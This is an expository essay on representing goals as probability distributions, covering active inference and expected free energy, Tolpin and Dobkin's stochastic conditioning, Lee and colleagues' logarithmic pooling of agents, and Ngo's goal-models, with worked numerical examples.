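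The score for the change from a small Gemma model to a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and, apart from a formatting mark, lowest for "Love". "Freedom" also scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models of various sizes. To check the method, Christian and colleagues trained a copy of Gemma to favour ten words about authority, and the weighted score found those words better than the other measures they tried.

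These scores are good evidence of a consistent difference between the two families, but Llama's developers did not create it by rewarding Gemma for saying "Freedom". The calculated reward combines every difference between the models, including the text they learned from and how their developers later trained them. The scores are also weighted, so they are no longer differences in reward. A word can score highly because one model is much more likely to use it than the other, or because both use it often and one is slightly more likely to.

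## Agents that try to match a preferred distribution

An agent that minimises only the KL divergence to its preference distribution does not maximise expected utility, as agent 1's choice between B and a coin toss showed. Active inference, a theory of behaviour developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, is built around agents that minimise this kind of divergence. In this theory, a goal is a probability distribution over what the agent will observe, and the agent acts to make its observations resemble that distribution. For example, someone whose preferred body temperatures concentrate around 37°C might put on a coat when she predicts lower ones. *The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013), which presents an early version of the theory, describes action as minimising the KL divergence between the states an agent desires and those it can attain.

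### Matching and maximising

Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021), in *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, distinguish two ways to pursue a preferred distribution P. An agent can choose the action whose lottery L over outcomes has the lowest cross-entropy with P, which maximises expected utility. Or it can choose the action with the lowest KL(L‖P), in which case we can call it a matching agent. A matching agent favours lotteries whose outcomes are probable under P but also spread out, because KL(L‖P) is the cross-entropy minus the entropy of L.

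Suppose there are two outcomes, A and B, and P gives each a probability of 0.5.

| Option | Cross-entropy | KL divergence to P |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A for certain | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| B for certain | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Fair coin between A and B | 0.693 | 0 |

An agent that minimises cross-entropy is indifferent among all three options. The matching agent is indifferent between A and B but strictly prefers the coin toss to either, which violates the independence axiom. Mixing A with B in equal parts gives the coin toss, and mixing B with B gives B. Because the agent is indifferent between A and B, independence requires it to be indifferent between these two mixtures. No utility function can represent the matching agent's preferences, because the expected utility of the coin toss is the average of two equal numbers and can't be higher than both.

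A matching agent can turn down a guarantee of its favourite outcome. If agent 1 were a matching agent with α = 1, it would prefer a lottery with the same probabilities as its preference distribution to getting A for certain, even though the lottery has a 19% chance of C, its worst outcome. With α = 8, its favourite lottery would give A 98% of the time and C 0.03% of the time.

So α affects a matching agent's choices. Minimising KL(L‖P) is the same as maximising

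EU(L) + H(L)/α,

where H(L) is the entropy of L. The smaller α is, the more expected utility the agent will give up for a wider spread of outcomes. An expected-utility maximiser's choices are compatible with every α, but a matching agent has exactly one favourite lottery, which is P itself. We could therefore compare two matching agents by asking each for its favourite lottery, without choosing a zero or a unit.

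This would still not measure how strongly each agent wants anything. If one agent cared twice as much as the other about both utility and entropy, they would have the same favourite lottery. The comparison also depends on how we divide up outcomes, as it did with the exponential rule. Suppose A is a train journey from either of two platforms, and P gives each version a probability of 0.25. A journey from a known platform then has a divergence of 1.386, and tossing a coin for the platform lowers this to 0.693. The agent would give something up for the coin toss, although it likes the platforms equally.

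### Whether people behave like this

When one option pays off 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often choose the better option on about 90% of trials instead of always. Psychologists call this probability matching and usually treat it as a mistake. Millidge and colleagues think that trying to match a preferred distribution may explain this behaviour. They argue that it follows from minimising a divergence, and that the extra exploration may help when payoffs change.

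Agents that try to match a preferred distribution over outcomes will choose options in proportion to how often they pay only for some preferred distributions. If one option pays on 90% of trials and the other on 10%, someone who picks the better option 90% of the time wins on 82% of trials. When the outcomes are winning and losing, this is the best match for a person whose preferred chance of winning is 0.82. A person whose preferred chance is 0.9 or higher should always pick the better option.

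Two experiments tested more directly whether people value entropy. *Evidence for surprise minimization over value maximization in choice behavior* offered people pairs of lotteries over snacks they had rated. It predicted their choices from the differences in expected utility, variance and entropy between the lotteries, and favoured the account that includes entropy. *The Dopaminergic Midbrain Encodes the Expected Certainty about Desired Outcomes* fitted two models to the choices of 24 people. For 21 of them, the model that minimised KL divergence explained more of the variation than expected utility alone, but the difference was small (an R² of 0.81 compared with 0.78). The results suggest that people like some variety in what might happen, but are much weaker evidence that people try to match a particular distribution.

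### Risk and ambiguity

Most recent models in active inference use a different quantity, expected free energy, because agents often can't observe the state of the world directly. It has two parts:

expected free energy = risk + ambiguity.

Risk is KL(L‖P), where L is the agent's prediction of what it will observe if it takes an action. Ambiguity is the average entropy of the observations given the hidden state, which measures how unpredictable they would be even to someone who knew the state. The agent prefers actions with a lower sum of risk and ambiguity.

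Suppose a diner wants a good meal, and her preferred distribution assigns probability 0.8 to a good meal and 0.2 to a poor one. Her usual café serves a good meal 70% of the time, and she has no way to learn in advance which meals will be good. A new café has a cook who she thinks is equally likely to be excellent, so that every meal is good, or terrible, so that every meal is poor.

The risk at the usual café is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.8) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.2) = 0.028, and the ambiguity is the entropy of (0.7, 0.3), which is 0.611. At the new café the risk is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223. The ambiguity there is zero, because someone who knew the cook would know what the meal would be like.

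| | Usual café | New café |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-entropy | 0.639 | 0.916 |
| Risk (KL divergence) | 0.028 | 0.223 |
| Ambiguity | 0.611 | 0 |
| Expected free energy | 0.639 | 0.223 |

A diner who minimises expected free energy goes to the new café, although she is less likely to eat well there. One who minimises cross-entropy or KL divergence goes to the usual café.

The three quantities differ in how much of the uncertainty about the meal they subtract. Cross-entropy subtracts none of it, and KL divergence subtracts all of it. Expected free energy subtracts only the part from which the diner would learn about the hidden state, so it equals the cross-entropy minus the expected information gain. She would learn everything about the cook from one meal at the new café, so expected free energy subtracts that meal's whole entropy of 0.693, but it subtracts nothing for the usual café, where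 she would learn nothing.

This makes information valuable to the diner even if she can't use it. She would choose the new café for her last meal before leaving town for good. An expected-utility maximiser who wants as many good meals as possible would try it only if she had at least three meals left, because with fewer she couldn't expect to gain enough from knowing about the cook.

This agent's ranking of a lottery also depends on how we model the randomness, not only on the lottery's probabilities. If the hidden state includes how the coin toss between A and B landed, the toss has zero ambiguity and an expected free energy of 0, compared with 0.693 for A or B, so the agent prefers the toss. If we treat the toss as noise in the observation, its ambiguity is 0.693, and the agent is indifferent among all three.

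### Whether exploration follows from the theory

Designers of learning systems often add a curiosity bonus to the system's reward. Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, argue that active inference makes such bonuses unnecessary because it treats seeking information as part of being an agent. They consider an agent and its environment evolving together, and assume that the agent responds deterministically to the environment. They interpret the distribution of future events given the agent's history as its preferences, and the distribution given both its history and its next actions as its predictions. The negative log probability of a course of action then equals its expected free energy, so the agent is most likely to take the course of action with the lowest expected free energy.

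However, the derivation assumes that the environment's path completely determines what the agent observes. Observations then have no entropy once the path is known, so the ambiguity term disappears. The derivation therefore covers agents for which expected free energy is just risk, and doesn't justify adding ambiguity for an agent with noisy senses, such as the diner at her usual café.

Da Costa and colleagues illustrate the theory with a T-shaped maze. An agent starts in the middle and makes two moves. One of the top arms pays $1,000 for each move spent there and the other costs $1,000, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It can find out from a cue in the bottom arm. Going to the cue and then to the paying arm earns $1,000 for certain. Going straight to a top arm earns $2,000 or nothing, with equal probability. They report that an active inference agent goes to the cue, as most people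 do, while an agent that maximises expected reward moves at random because every location pays zero on average.

This is not a fair test of reward maximisation, since the reward-maximising agent considers only its first move. If it planned both moves, it would leave the middle, because knowing where the money is would be worth $1,000 on the second move. It would then be indifferent between the cue and a top arm, and a concave utility function for money would make it choose the cue. The preferences in the example don't clearly favour the cue for the active inference agent either. The log probability of the paying arm is as far above that of a neutral location as the losing arm's is below it, so a top arm is on average as preferable as the cue, and the two have equal risk and no ambiguity.

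In *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) challenge the claim that exploration follows from the principles of active inference. Active inference describes perception as minimising variational free energy, which is low when an agent's beliefs about hidden states explain its observations without moving far from its earlier beliefs. Researchers often present expected free energy as variational free energy applied to the future. Millidge and colleagues derive what they consider the natural extension to the future, and find that it penalises information gain. Expected free energy equals this extension minus the information gain, so they conclude that the drive to explore is built into its definition.

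They propose that agents should instead minimise the KL divergence between predicted and desired futures, including hidden states as well as observations. This divergence also contains a term for information gain, and its rationale is simple, since the agent tries to make the future it predicts match the one it wants. But it rewards unpredictable observations too, whether or not they are informative. If the diner used it, her scores would equal the risks in the table, and she would stay with her usual café.

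Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) explain in *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* that minimising expected free energy is equivalent to minimising variational free energy in a model with additional "epistemic priors". This makes the mathematics more unified, but the agent still explores because of something the modeller has added, in this case the priors.

### Wanting and expecting

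A more basic difficulty is that active inference often writes preferences as predictions. The English verb "expect" has the same ambiguity. A teacher who says she expects silence may be predicting it or ordering it. McGregor, Baltieri and Buckley coined the word "expectance" in *A Minimal Active Inference Agent* (2015) for both beliefs and desires about the future.

McGregor and colleagues point out that the difference between predicting and intending matters when the expected outcome doesn't happen. If someone's arm stays still when she predicted it would move left, she should change her prediction, but if she intended it to move left, she should push harder. An agent that treats its expectances as both predictions and intentions may do some of each, which they see as a possible strength. Someone whose arm is tied might move it as far as it will go, learn its limits and settle for a smaller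 movement.

If an agent's preferred distribution can change to fit what happens, it is a less reliable guide to the agent's goals. Two agents may come to have similar distributions because they live in similar surroundings, even if they would choose differently with more options.

McGregor and colleagues simulated an agent that moves around a ring of cells and senses the concentration of a chemical. They avoided the ambiguity by giving the agent one distribution for where it believes it is and another for where it wants to be. The agent updates the first using its sensor and chooses its movements to bring about the second.

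In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026) apply the same separation to the general theory, using a forecast distribution for what the agent predicts and a target distribution for what it wants. They also prove that mixing the two can make the agent want exactly what it already expected. Suppose the target and the agent's model of the world give the same probability to each observation in each state, and to each state after each observation. By Bayes' theorem, the target must then give each state the same probability as the agent's prior beliefs do. Champion and colleagues found both assumptions in some earlier papers, but say that more recent work avoids making them together.

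Even with a separate target, an agent's preferences about observations can conflict with how its senses work. Suppose a gauge reads "high" 60% of the time when the pressure is high and 40% of the time when it is low. An operator wants it to read "high" 80% of the time, but even constant high pressure would produce that reading only 60% of the time. Matching her target would require high pressure to have a probability of 2 and low pressure a probability of −1, so no distribution over pressures can produce the readings she wants.

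Researchers define risk sometimes over observations and sometimes over hidden states. Champion and colleagues compare four common formulas for expected free energy. If the target and the model use the same mapping from states to observations, risk over states plus ambiguity is never lower than risk over observations plus ambiguity. The two sums are equal when observations reveal the state perfectly. Champion and colleagues found a published justification only for the formula with risk over states, but they could relate all four formulas only by starting from risk over observations. Anyone comparing two agents' targets therefore has to check that both are over observations or both are over states. For example, two operators who want the same gauge readings may want different pressures if their gauges differ.

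### Bob, Alice and two bars

Tolpin and Dobkin (2021), in *Bob and Alice Go to a Bar*, use preference distributions in another way, with probabilistic programs. These are programs that make random choices, so that a user can specify some results and infer which choices probably led to them. Ordinary conditioning fixes a result at a single value. Tolpin and Dobkin use stochastic conditioning, which specifies a whole distribution D for the result y. Each possible choice x has its prior probability multiplied by

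exp(Σ D(y) ln p(y | x)),

where p(y | x) is the probability of y given x, and the program then normalises the products. The exponent is minus the cross-entropy when results come from D and we measure surprise by p(y | x), so choices that make D less surprising get more weight.

In Tolpin and Dobkin's example, Bob and Alice want to meet, but Bob has left his phone at home. Each would normally go to the first of two bars 55% of the time. An earlier approach conditioned Alice's choice on the two of them meeting, which raises her probability of going to the first bar to 60%. Tolpin and Dobkin object that this treats a future meeting as if it had already happened, and that it represents her taste in bars as a probability but her wish to meet Bob as a requirement.

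They describe both with probabilities. Let b be the probability that Alice would choose the first bar if she didn't care about meeting Bob. Let m be the probability that she would go to Bob's bar if she knew which it was and had no preference between the bars. The program treats m as the probability that Bob is in whichever bar Alice chooses, and conditions on her actual belief that he will be in the first bar with probability q. If a is her resulting probability of going there,

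ln(a/(1 − a)) = ln(b/(1 − b)) + (2q − 1)·ln(m/(1 − m)).

The logarithms on the right act as rewards, one for choosing the first bar over the second and one for meeting Bob. This is the softmax rule with expected rewards, but Tolpin and Dobkin obtain the rewards from the probabilities instead of assuming them. Alice isn't a matching agent, because each bar's expected reward changes linearly with q, as expected utility requires. Her choice is random, but she doesn't value a wider spread of outcomes.

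Suppose b is 0.55 and m is 0.9 for both Alice and Bob. If Alice assumes that Bob will follow his usual habits, she goes to the first bar with probability 0.60. If she assumes that he has reasoned about her in the same way, the probability rises to 0.66, and with further rounds of reasoning it approaches 0.85. They can also coordinate when their tastes differ. If b is 0.75 for Alice and 0.45 for Bob, and m is 0.75 for both, Alice ends up choosing the first bar with probability 0.79 and Bob with probability 0.61.

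The reasoning doesn't always converge. If Alice and Bob both strongly want to avoid each other, with m = 0.05, each extra round of reasoning makes them switch bars with growing confidence. The same happens if Bob is eager to meet Alice and she is equally eager to avoid him, but their choices converge when these preferences are mild.

Tolpin and Dobkin argue that random choice can be optimal. In their example, Bob has scrambled eggs on about 60% of mornings and porridge on the rest, and would be less happy with eggs every day. This is plausible, but it doesn't require giving up expected utility. If the outcomes are whole months of breakfasts, Bob can maximise expected utility by choosing a varied month, without leaving each morning to chance.

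Because Bob's and Alice's preferences have the same form, we can compare them directly. If m is 0.9 for Bob and 0.75 for Alice, he would go to her bar more reliably than she would go to his, in situations that differ only in who is choosing. We don't need to choose a zero or a unit for this comparison. But Bob wouldn't necessarily enjoy the meeting more. Alice may want to see him just as much but be less consistent in her choices, which would bring all her probabilities closer to one half.

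## Combining agents that are defined by their distributions

Alice and Bob remain separate agents who each try to predict what the other will do. Lee and colleagues instead ask when several agents can merge into one in a way that benefits them all. In their framework, an agent is a probability distribution P over a finite set of outcomes, with every probability above zero, and its utility for an outcome x is ln P(x). They take this view of goals from active inference and add a way to combine them. They want the same mathematics to describe a group of people, one person, and the competing desires within that person.

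### Two ways to pool distributions

Suppose n agents have distributions P₁ to Pₙ, and positive weights β₁ to βₙ that add up to 1. The linear pool is their weighted average, Σ βᵢPᵢ(x). We get this distribution if we pick an agent at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and then draw an outcome from that agent's distribution. The logarithmic pool is their weighted geometric mean, normalised so that the probabilities add up to 1:

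P(x) = P₁(x)^β₁ × … × Pₙ(x)^βₙ / Z.

An agent that dislikes an outcome can do more to block it in the logarithmic pool than in the linear pool. Suppose one agent gives an outcome a probability of 0.5 and another gives it 0.0001. With equal weights, the linear pool gives it about 0.25, while the logarithmic pool takes the geometric mean, which is about 0.007 before normalization.

Lee and colleagues obtain the logarithmic pool by adding up utilities. They let the group's utility be

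U(x) = Σ βᵢ ln Pᵢ(x),

and turn it into a distribution with a softmax. The exponential of a sum is a product, so exp(U(x)) is the product in the formula for the pool. The group's utility is therefore a weighted sum of its members' utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

Suppose each distribution comes from the exponential rule, so that ln Pᵢ(x) = αᵢuᵢ(x) − ln Zᵢ. The group's utility is then Σ βᵢαᵢuᵢ(x) plus a constant, so each member's influence depends on αᵢ as well as its weight βᵢ. If two agents have equal weights but α values of 8 and 1, the first agent's utilities count eight times as much. Choosing fair weights therefore requires a common unit of utility, which the agents' preferences don't provide.

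Both pools also minimise a KL divergence. For any distribution Q,

Σ βᵢ·KL(Q‖Pᵢ) = KL(Q‖P) − ln Z,

where P is the logarithmic pool. The right-hand side is smallest when Q = P. Matching agents, which want the lottery they face to have a low divergence from their preferred distribution, would therefore arrive at the logarithmic pool if they minimised their weighted average divergence. The linear pool minimises the divergences in the other direction, KL(Pᵢ‖Q).

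### What counts as a gain

An agent's welfare gap is the change in its expected log score when outcomes follow the pool instead of its own distribution:

Δᵢ = Σ P(x) ln Pᵢ(x) − Σ Pᵢ(x) ln Pᵢ(x).

The agent gains from joining if Δᵢ is positive. Under the exponential rule, ln Z cancels and the gap becomes

Δᵢ = α·(EUᵢ(P) − EUᵢ(Pᵢ)),

where EUᵢ is expected utility for agent i. So an agent gains exactly when it would choose the pool over its own distribution if someone offered it both as lotteries.

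This assumes, unusually, that an agent outside the pool draws outcomes from Pᵢ and judges them by their average log probability. Only such an agent can gain from pooling. An expected-utility maximiser that could choose freely would take its favourite outcome for certain, and no pool could improve on that. A matching agent would bring about Pᵢ, but it would judge the result by its divergence from Pᵢ, which is already zero, so it couldn't gain either. The assumption suits a language model better than it suits most people, since a language model at least draws its words from its own distribution.

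### Why two outcomes are not enough

Lee and colleagues prove that if there are only two outcomes and two agents have different distributions over them, no weights can make one agent better off without making the other worse off. Let xᵢ be the probability that agent i gives to outcome A, and let x be the pool's probability of A. Then

Δᵢ = [x ln xᵢ + (1 − x) ln(1 − xᵢ)] − [xᵢ ln xᵢ + (1 − xᵢ) ln(1 − xᵢ)] = (x − xᵢ)·ln(xᵢ/(1 − xᵢ)).

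The logarithm is positive if agent i prefers A and negative if it prefers B. The agent therefore gains only if the pool gives the agent's favourite outcome more probability than the agent does.

The pool's odds of A are a weighted geometric mean of the two agents' odds:

x/(1 − x) = (x₁/(1 − x₁))^β₁ × (x₂/(1 − x₂))^β₂.

So x lies strictly between x₁ and x₂. If both agents prefer A, the pool gives A less probability than the agent with the higher xᵢ does, and that agent loses. The same argument applies if both prefer B. If they prefer different outcomes, the pool gives each agent's favourite less probability than that agent does, and both lose. If one agent is indifferent, its gap is zero, and the pool moves the probability of the other agent's favourite closer to one half, so the other agent loses.

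For example, let agent 1 give A a probability of 0.9 and agent 2 give it 0.6. Their odds for A are 9 and 1.5, so with equal weights the pool's odds are √13.5, or 3.67, and its probability of A is 0.79. When outcomes are drawn from the pool instead of each agent's own distribution, agent 2's expected log score rises by 0.08 and agent 1's falls by 0.25.

But both agents prefer A, and there are only two outcomes, so both would choose whichever lottery gives the higher chance of A. They conflict in this framework because they differ in α, which makes one distribution more concentrated than the other.

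### Three outcomes and the running example

With three outcomes, two agents can both gain. Agents 1 and 2 in the running example both rank A first, but agent 1 ranks B second and agent 2 ranks C second. The table shows their logarithmic pool with equal weights.

| α | Agent 1 (A, B, C) | Agent 2 (A, B, C) | Pool (A, B, C) | Welfare gap of each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 0.506, 0.186, 0.307 | 0.514, 0.243, 0.243 | −0.024 |
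| 4 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.867, 0.016, 0.117 | 0.909, 0.045, 0.045 | +0.026 |
| 8 | 0.982, 0.018, 0.0003 | 0.982, 0.0003, 0.018 | 0.995, 0.002, 0.002 | +0.045 |

Each agent's expected log score rises from −0.441 to −0.415 when α = 4, but both scores fall when α = 1. The change from loss to gain occurs at an α of about 3.3.

When α = 4, joining the pool moves 0.072 of agent 1's probability away from B, with 59% of it going to A and 41% to C. Agent 1 finds B as good as an even chance of A or C, so it gains from this trade. When α = 1, the pool moves 0.064 away from B, but only 12% of it goes to A, so agent 1 loses. Agent 2 makes the same trade with B and C reversed.

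The two agents' preferences between lotteries don't change from row to row of the table. Even complete knowledge of those preferences isn't enough to tell whether the agents would benefit from forming a group, because that depends on α.

Whether both agents gain also depends on their weights. When α = 4, both gain only if agent 1's weight is between about 0.39 and 0.61. Outside that range, the agent with less weight loses, because too much probability goes to the other agent's second choice.

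Agents 1 and 3 have different favourites, and pooling with equal weights makes both worse off when α = 1. When α = 4, their losses grow to 0.37 for agent 1 and 0.13 for agent 3. A higher α increases both the value of a shared favourite to a group and the losses from disagreeing about the favourite.

To prove that such gains are possible in general, Lee and colleagues use agents similar to agents 1 and 2. Every agent gives most of its probability to a shared outcome, a little to a private outcome of its own, and almost none to the others' private outcomes. For two agents, the distributions might be (0.899, 0.1, 0.001) and (0.899, 0.001, 0.1). The pool with equal weights is about (0.978, 0.011, 0.011), and each agent's expected log score rises by 0.13. Each agent's private outcome loses most of its probability in the pool because the other agent gives it almost none, and most of the probability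 this frees goes to the shared outcome. Such examples exist for any number of agents and any positive weights, provided there are at least three outcomes.

### Why the linear pool never benefits everyone

The linear pool for agents 1 and 2 at α = 4 is (0.867, 0.067, 0.067). It gives A no more probability than the agents do, and it moves some probability from each agent's second choice to that agent's worst outcome. Each agent loses 0.10.

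Lee and colleagues show that something similar happens with any number of outcomes. Unless all the distributions are the same, at least one agent loses from linear pooling. For the linear pool P, the weighted sum of the welfare gaps is

Σ βᵢΔᵢ = [Σ βᵢH(Pᵢ) − H(P)] − Σ βᵢ·KL(P‖Pᵢ),

where H is entropy. Averaging different distributions produces one that is more spread out than its members are on average, so the bracket is negative. KL divergences are never negative, so the whole sum is below zero and somebody must lose.

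The same formula holds for the logarithmic pool, but there the bracket can be positive. At α = 4, agents 1 and 2 each have an entropy of 0.441, while their linear pool has 0.485 and their logarithmic pool has 0.367.

### Agents that no weights can reconcile

In some groups, no choice of weights lets every agent gain from a logarithmic pool. Suppose three agents have A, B and C as their favourites, and each gives its favourite a probability of 0.8 and the other two outcomes 0.1 each. With equal weights, the pool is uniform, so the probability of each agent's favourite falls to 1/3. If the first agent has a weight of 0.8 and the others have 0.1 each, the probability of A is still only 0.68.

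Lee and colleagues use agents of this kind to prove that, for some sets of agents, every choice of weights leaves somebody worse off. Their proof assumes that no weight is below some positive minimum and that the agents are very sure of their favourites. For these agents, a simpler argument works without either assumption. In each agent's own distribution, its favourite is 8 times as likely as any other outcome. In the pool, agent i's favourite is 8^(βᵢ − βₖ) times as likely as agent k's. The weights are positive and sum to 1, so any two differ by less than 1 and this ratio is below 8. Each agent's favourite therefore has a probability below 0.8 in the pool, and all three agents are worse off.

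Very similar agents may also be unable to gain together. Lee and colleagues consider members whose distributions differ only slightly from the pool. To a first approximation, the weighted sum of their gains is zero, so one member can gain only if another loses. They conclude that a group of near-copies can't benefit all its members, but their theorem makes an exception for cases where every first-order gain is zero. For example, agents with the distributions (0.9, 0.055, 0.045) and (0.9, 0.045, 0.055) are nearly identical, yet with equal weights each gains about 0.0003. Their differences balance, so their first-order gains are zero, and the small effects that remain benefit both.

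### A parent and its parts

We can also treat a single agent as a group. Lee and colleagues define a parent agent as the logarithmic pool of several parts. Replacing the parent with its parts leaves any larger pool unchanged if the parts divide the parent's weight in the same proportions as their weights in the parent's own pool.

However, the parts may lose even if the parent gains. Lee and colleagues give the example of a person who benefits from belonging to a productive group, although the part of them that wants to sleep does not. We can construct another example from agent 1, whose utilities for A, B and C are 1, 0.5 and 0. These are the averages of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), so we can split the agent into one part that cares only about A and another that cares only about B.

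| Probability of the part's favourite at α = 4 | The part alone | Agent 1 alone | Pool of agents 1 and 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Part that wants A | 0.999 | 0.867 | 0.909 |
| Part that wants B | 0.965 | 0.117 | 0.045 |

Agent 1 gains 0.026 from joining agent 2, but the welfare gaps of its parts are −0.72 and −3.68. Those gaps compare the merger with each part acting alone. Compared with staying inside agent 1, the part that wants A is better off after the merger and the part that wants B is worse off. This second comparison seems more relevant when the parts are a person's desires, since a desire can't leave the person who has it.

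In their proof, Lee and colleagues pool the parent with a more concentrated version of itself, and the parent gains. For example, suppose agent 1 has α = 1 and agent 2 has the same utilities but α = 3. Pooling them with equal weights gives the distribution for the same utilities with α = 2. This raises agent 1's expected log score by 0.13 and lowers agent 2's by 0.26. But the two agents would make the same choice between any two lotteries, so it is unclear what agent 1 has gained at agent 2's expense.

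We also can't tell from an agent's distribution what its parts are. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution with no zeros can be written as the logarithmic pool of any number of different distributions, for any weights of which at least two are positive. For instance, agent 1's utilities are also the averages of (2, 1, −1) and (0, 0, 1), so one of its parts could want only C, agent 1's worst outcome. To find out which division describes a real agent, we would need evidence about how it works inside.

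### Log probability as utility

Lee and colleagues use ln P as utility because of how developers train language models. The first stage of training usually maximises the average log probability that the model gives to the next piece of text, so they argue that log probability is the utility function that training optimises. They also point out that most of these networks compute the score for each possible next word as a sum, then apply a softmax to the scores. If we divide the scores into several contributions, the result has the form of a logarithmic pool.

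This is a good reason to study logarithmic pools in neural networks, but a weaker reason to treat ln P as a measure of a network's preferences. Training keeps the text fixed and changes the distribution to fit it, which rewards accurate predictions. To calculate a welfare gap, we instead hold the distribution fixed and ask whether different outcomes would score better, which rewards making likely things happen.

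Suppose a weather forecaster gives rain a probability of 0.9, and that is the true probability. Her expected log score is −0.325. If something made rain certain and her forecast stayed the same, her expected score would rise to −0.105, so she would have a positive welfare gap. But she may want a good score and still prefer dry weather.

The general definition that Lee and colleagues start from keeps beliefs and welfare separate, and under it their impossibility result for two outcomes no longer holds. Suppose one person is 90% sure that a coin will land heads but wants tails, and another is 90% sure of tails but wants heads. Their logarithmic pool with equal weights gives each side a probability of 50%. Each person now sees a 50% chance of getting what they want, up from 10%, so both count as gaining. But pooling their opinions doesn't change how the coin lands, so neither is better off.

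Merging belief and desire is less of a problem when the outcomes are a language model's own words. The model's probability of writing a sentence is then both a prediction of its behaviour and a description of how it tends to behave. We still can't infer the model's preferences from that probability, because even after training with rewards and a KL penalty, a sentence may be likely only because it was common in the text the model was first trained on.

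Dividing a network's scores into contributions also does not determine the weights. If two contributions add up to the scores, we can describe the result as an equal pool by doubling both, or as a pool with weights of 1/4 and 3/4 by multiplying the first by 4 and the second by 4/3. Multiplying a contribution this way has the same effect as changing α. The network's output is the same under either description, but the parts have different distributions and may have different welfare gaps.

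Lee and colleagues apply their framework to the "Waluigi effect", the observation that training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make it easier to get hostile responses from it. They treat the model as a logarithmic pool of personas. If training gives a helpful persona more weight but keeps the model's overall distribution almost the same, an opposed persona must also gain weight, unless personas similar to the helpful one lose it. They also prove that, to a first approximation, bringing out the opposed persona and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening the helpful persona alone. They use "persona" only as a heuristic name for a component of their probability model, and they don't claim to have identified such components inside any real language model.

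### Goals as models of the world

Richard Ngo, one of the three authors, later questioned whether a distribution over outcomes is enough to describe a goal. In *On Goal-Models* (2026), he proposes replacing utility functions with goal-models. A goal-model is the same kind of thing as an agent's world-model, except that it represents how the agent wants the world to be. He calls the idea inchoate, since he doesn't know exactly what a world-model is either.

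He sees it as an advantage that we can talk about the distance between a belief and a goal, and about moving towards a goal. He thinks neither makes sense for a utility function, because it is a different kind of object from a belief. If beliefs and goals are both distributions, we can use standard measures of the distance between them. Suppose agent 1's goal is its preference distribution for α = 1, and it currently gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The total variation distance between its belief and its goal is 0.41. If it finds a plan that changes these probabilities to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance falls to 0.01.

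But if the agent then finds a way to guarantee A, its favourite outcome, the distance rises to 0.49, which is more than at the start. The distance measures progress only for an agent that wants to match its distribution. We can also measure progress by how far the agent's expected utility is below the utility of its best outcome. For agent 1, that shortfall starts at 0.75, falls to 0.35 with the first plan, and reaches zero when A is certain.

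Ngo's other argument, which doesn't depend on distances, is that utility functions are "global but shallow" while goal-models are "local but deep". A utility function scores every possible world, so in practice it tends to use simple features, such as how much people consume. An architect who wants to build a great cathedral, by contrast, has a detailed idea of how its parts should fit together. She may be unable to say how far some other cathedral falls short, or what chance of building one cathedral would be as good as a given chance of building another. Ngo thinks these are the wrong questions to ask her, because she is always moving towards a single ideal.

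If he is right, the architect can't answer the standard gambles that define a utility function, and the distributions in Lee and colleagues' framework don't describe her either. Any distribution without zeros assigns every outcome a finite log probability, which determines an answer to every gamble. Her goal-model would have to be less complete.

Ngo is also dissatisfied with treating a world-model as a single distribution over observations. He compares this to describing a parliament by the probabilities of the laws it might pass, which leaves out the arguments and bargaining that produce them. He prefers to think of a world-model as many partial models that sometimes disagree. One formalism, the probabilistic dependency graph, combines such models by finding the distribution that is least inconsistent with them all. The logarithmic pool is similar in that it is the distribution with the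 lowest weighted divergence from its members. Ngo is suspicious of any overall measure of inconsistency, and would like a theory in which most disagreements between the partial models are resolved locally.

Ngo connects goal-models with control, in which an agent keeps correcting its course, as a rocket does on its way to a target. A chief executive can steer a company this way, but a student who hopes to become one first has to choose between very different plans. He suggests that people make even these choices by a kind of control, trying to preserve an identity, such as being a good person or a successful one.

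A commenter asked where identities come from and what makes one preferable to another. The reply was that people adopt identities that fit their earlier ones, that this process ultimately goes back to what their brains rewarded, and that an established identity can nevertheless survive a great deal of punishment. This gives rewards a role again, at least in explaining how a goal-model begins.

Another commenter compared a goal-model to a computer program and a utility function to a table of the program's outputs. We can sometimes work out a preference ordering from the program, perhaps only for part of the table. The program also contains information that the table leaves out, such as which things matter because of others. The commenter thinks an agent would need this information if it discovered that something it valued didn't exist and had to work out what to value instead.

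A third commenter offered decision transformers as a simple working example. These models learn from records of behaviour, such as Atari games, to predict what a player will do. To make one play well, we condition it on the player winning and use the action it predicts. This needs no utility function and takes little compute to run, but it doesn't reliably choose the action most likely to lead to a win. Suppose players make a common move 90% of the time and win 50% of those games, and make a rare move 10% of the time and win 90% of those games. The common move appears in 83% of the games they win, so a model that copies winners will usually make the worse move.

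## Reading preferences from how often each option is chosen

We can also infer an agent's preferences from its choices, if we know how its preferences affect them. Agent 1 prefers A to B, so an ideal version of it would always pick A. Real people and language models are less consistent, and if we ask them the same question many times, they may pick A 62% of the time and B the rest. In some models from psychology and economics, an agent picks an option more often the more it likes it, so we can infer utilities from frequencies. One of these models leads to the same exponential formula as before, but α now describes how consistently the agent chooses.

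### From pairs to menus

In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that the value a person sees in an option varies from one moment to the next, and that she picks whichever option looks better at the time. Suppose the values of x and y vary independently and follow normal distributions, with means μ(x) and μ(y) and variances σ²(x) and σ²(y). She then picks x over y with probability

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

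where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution.

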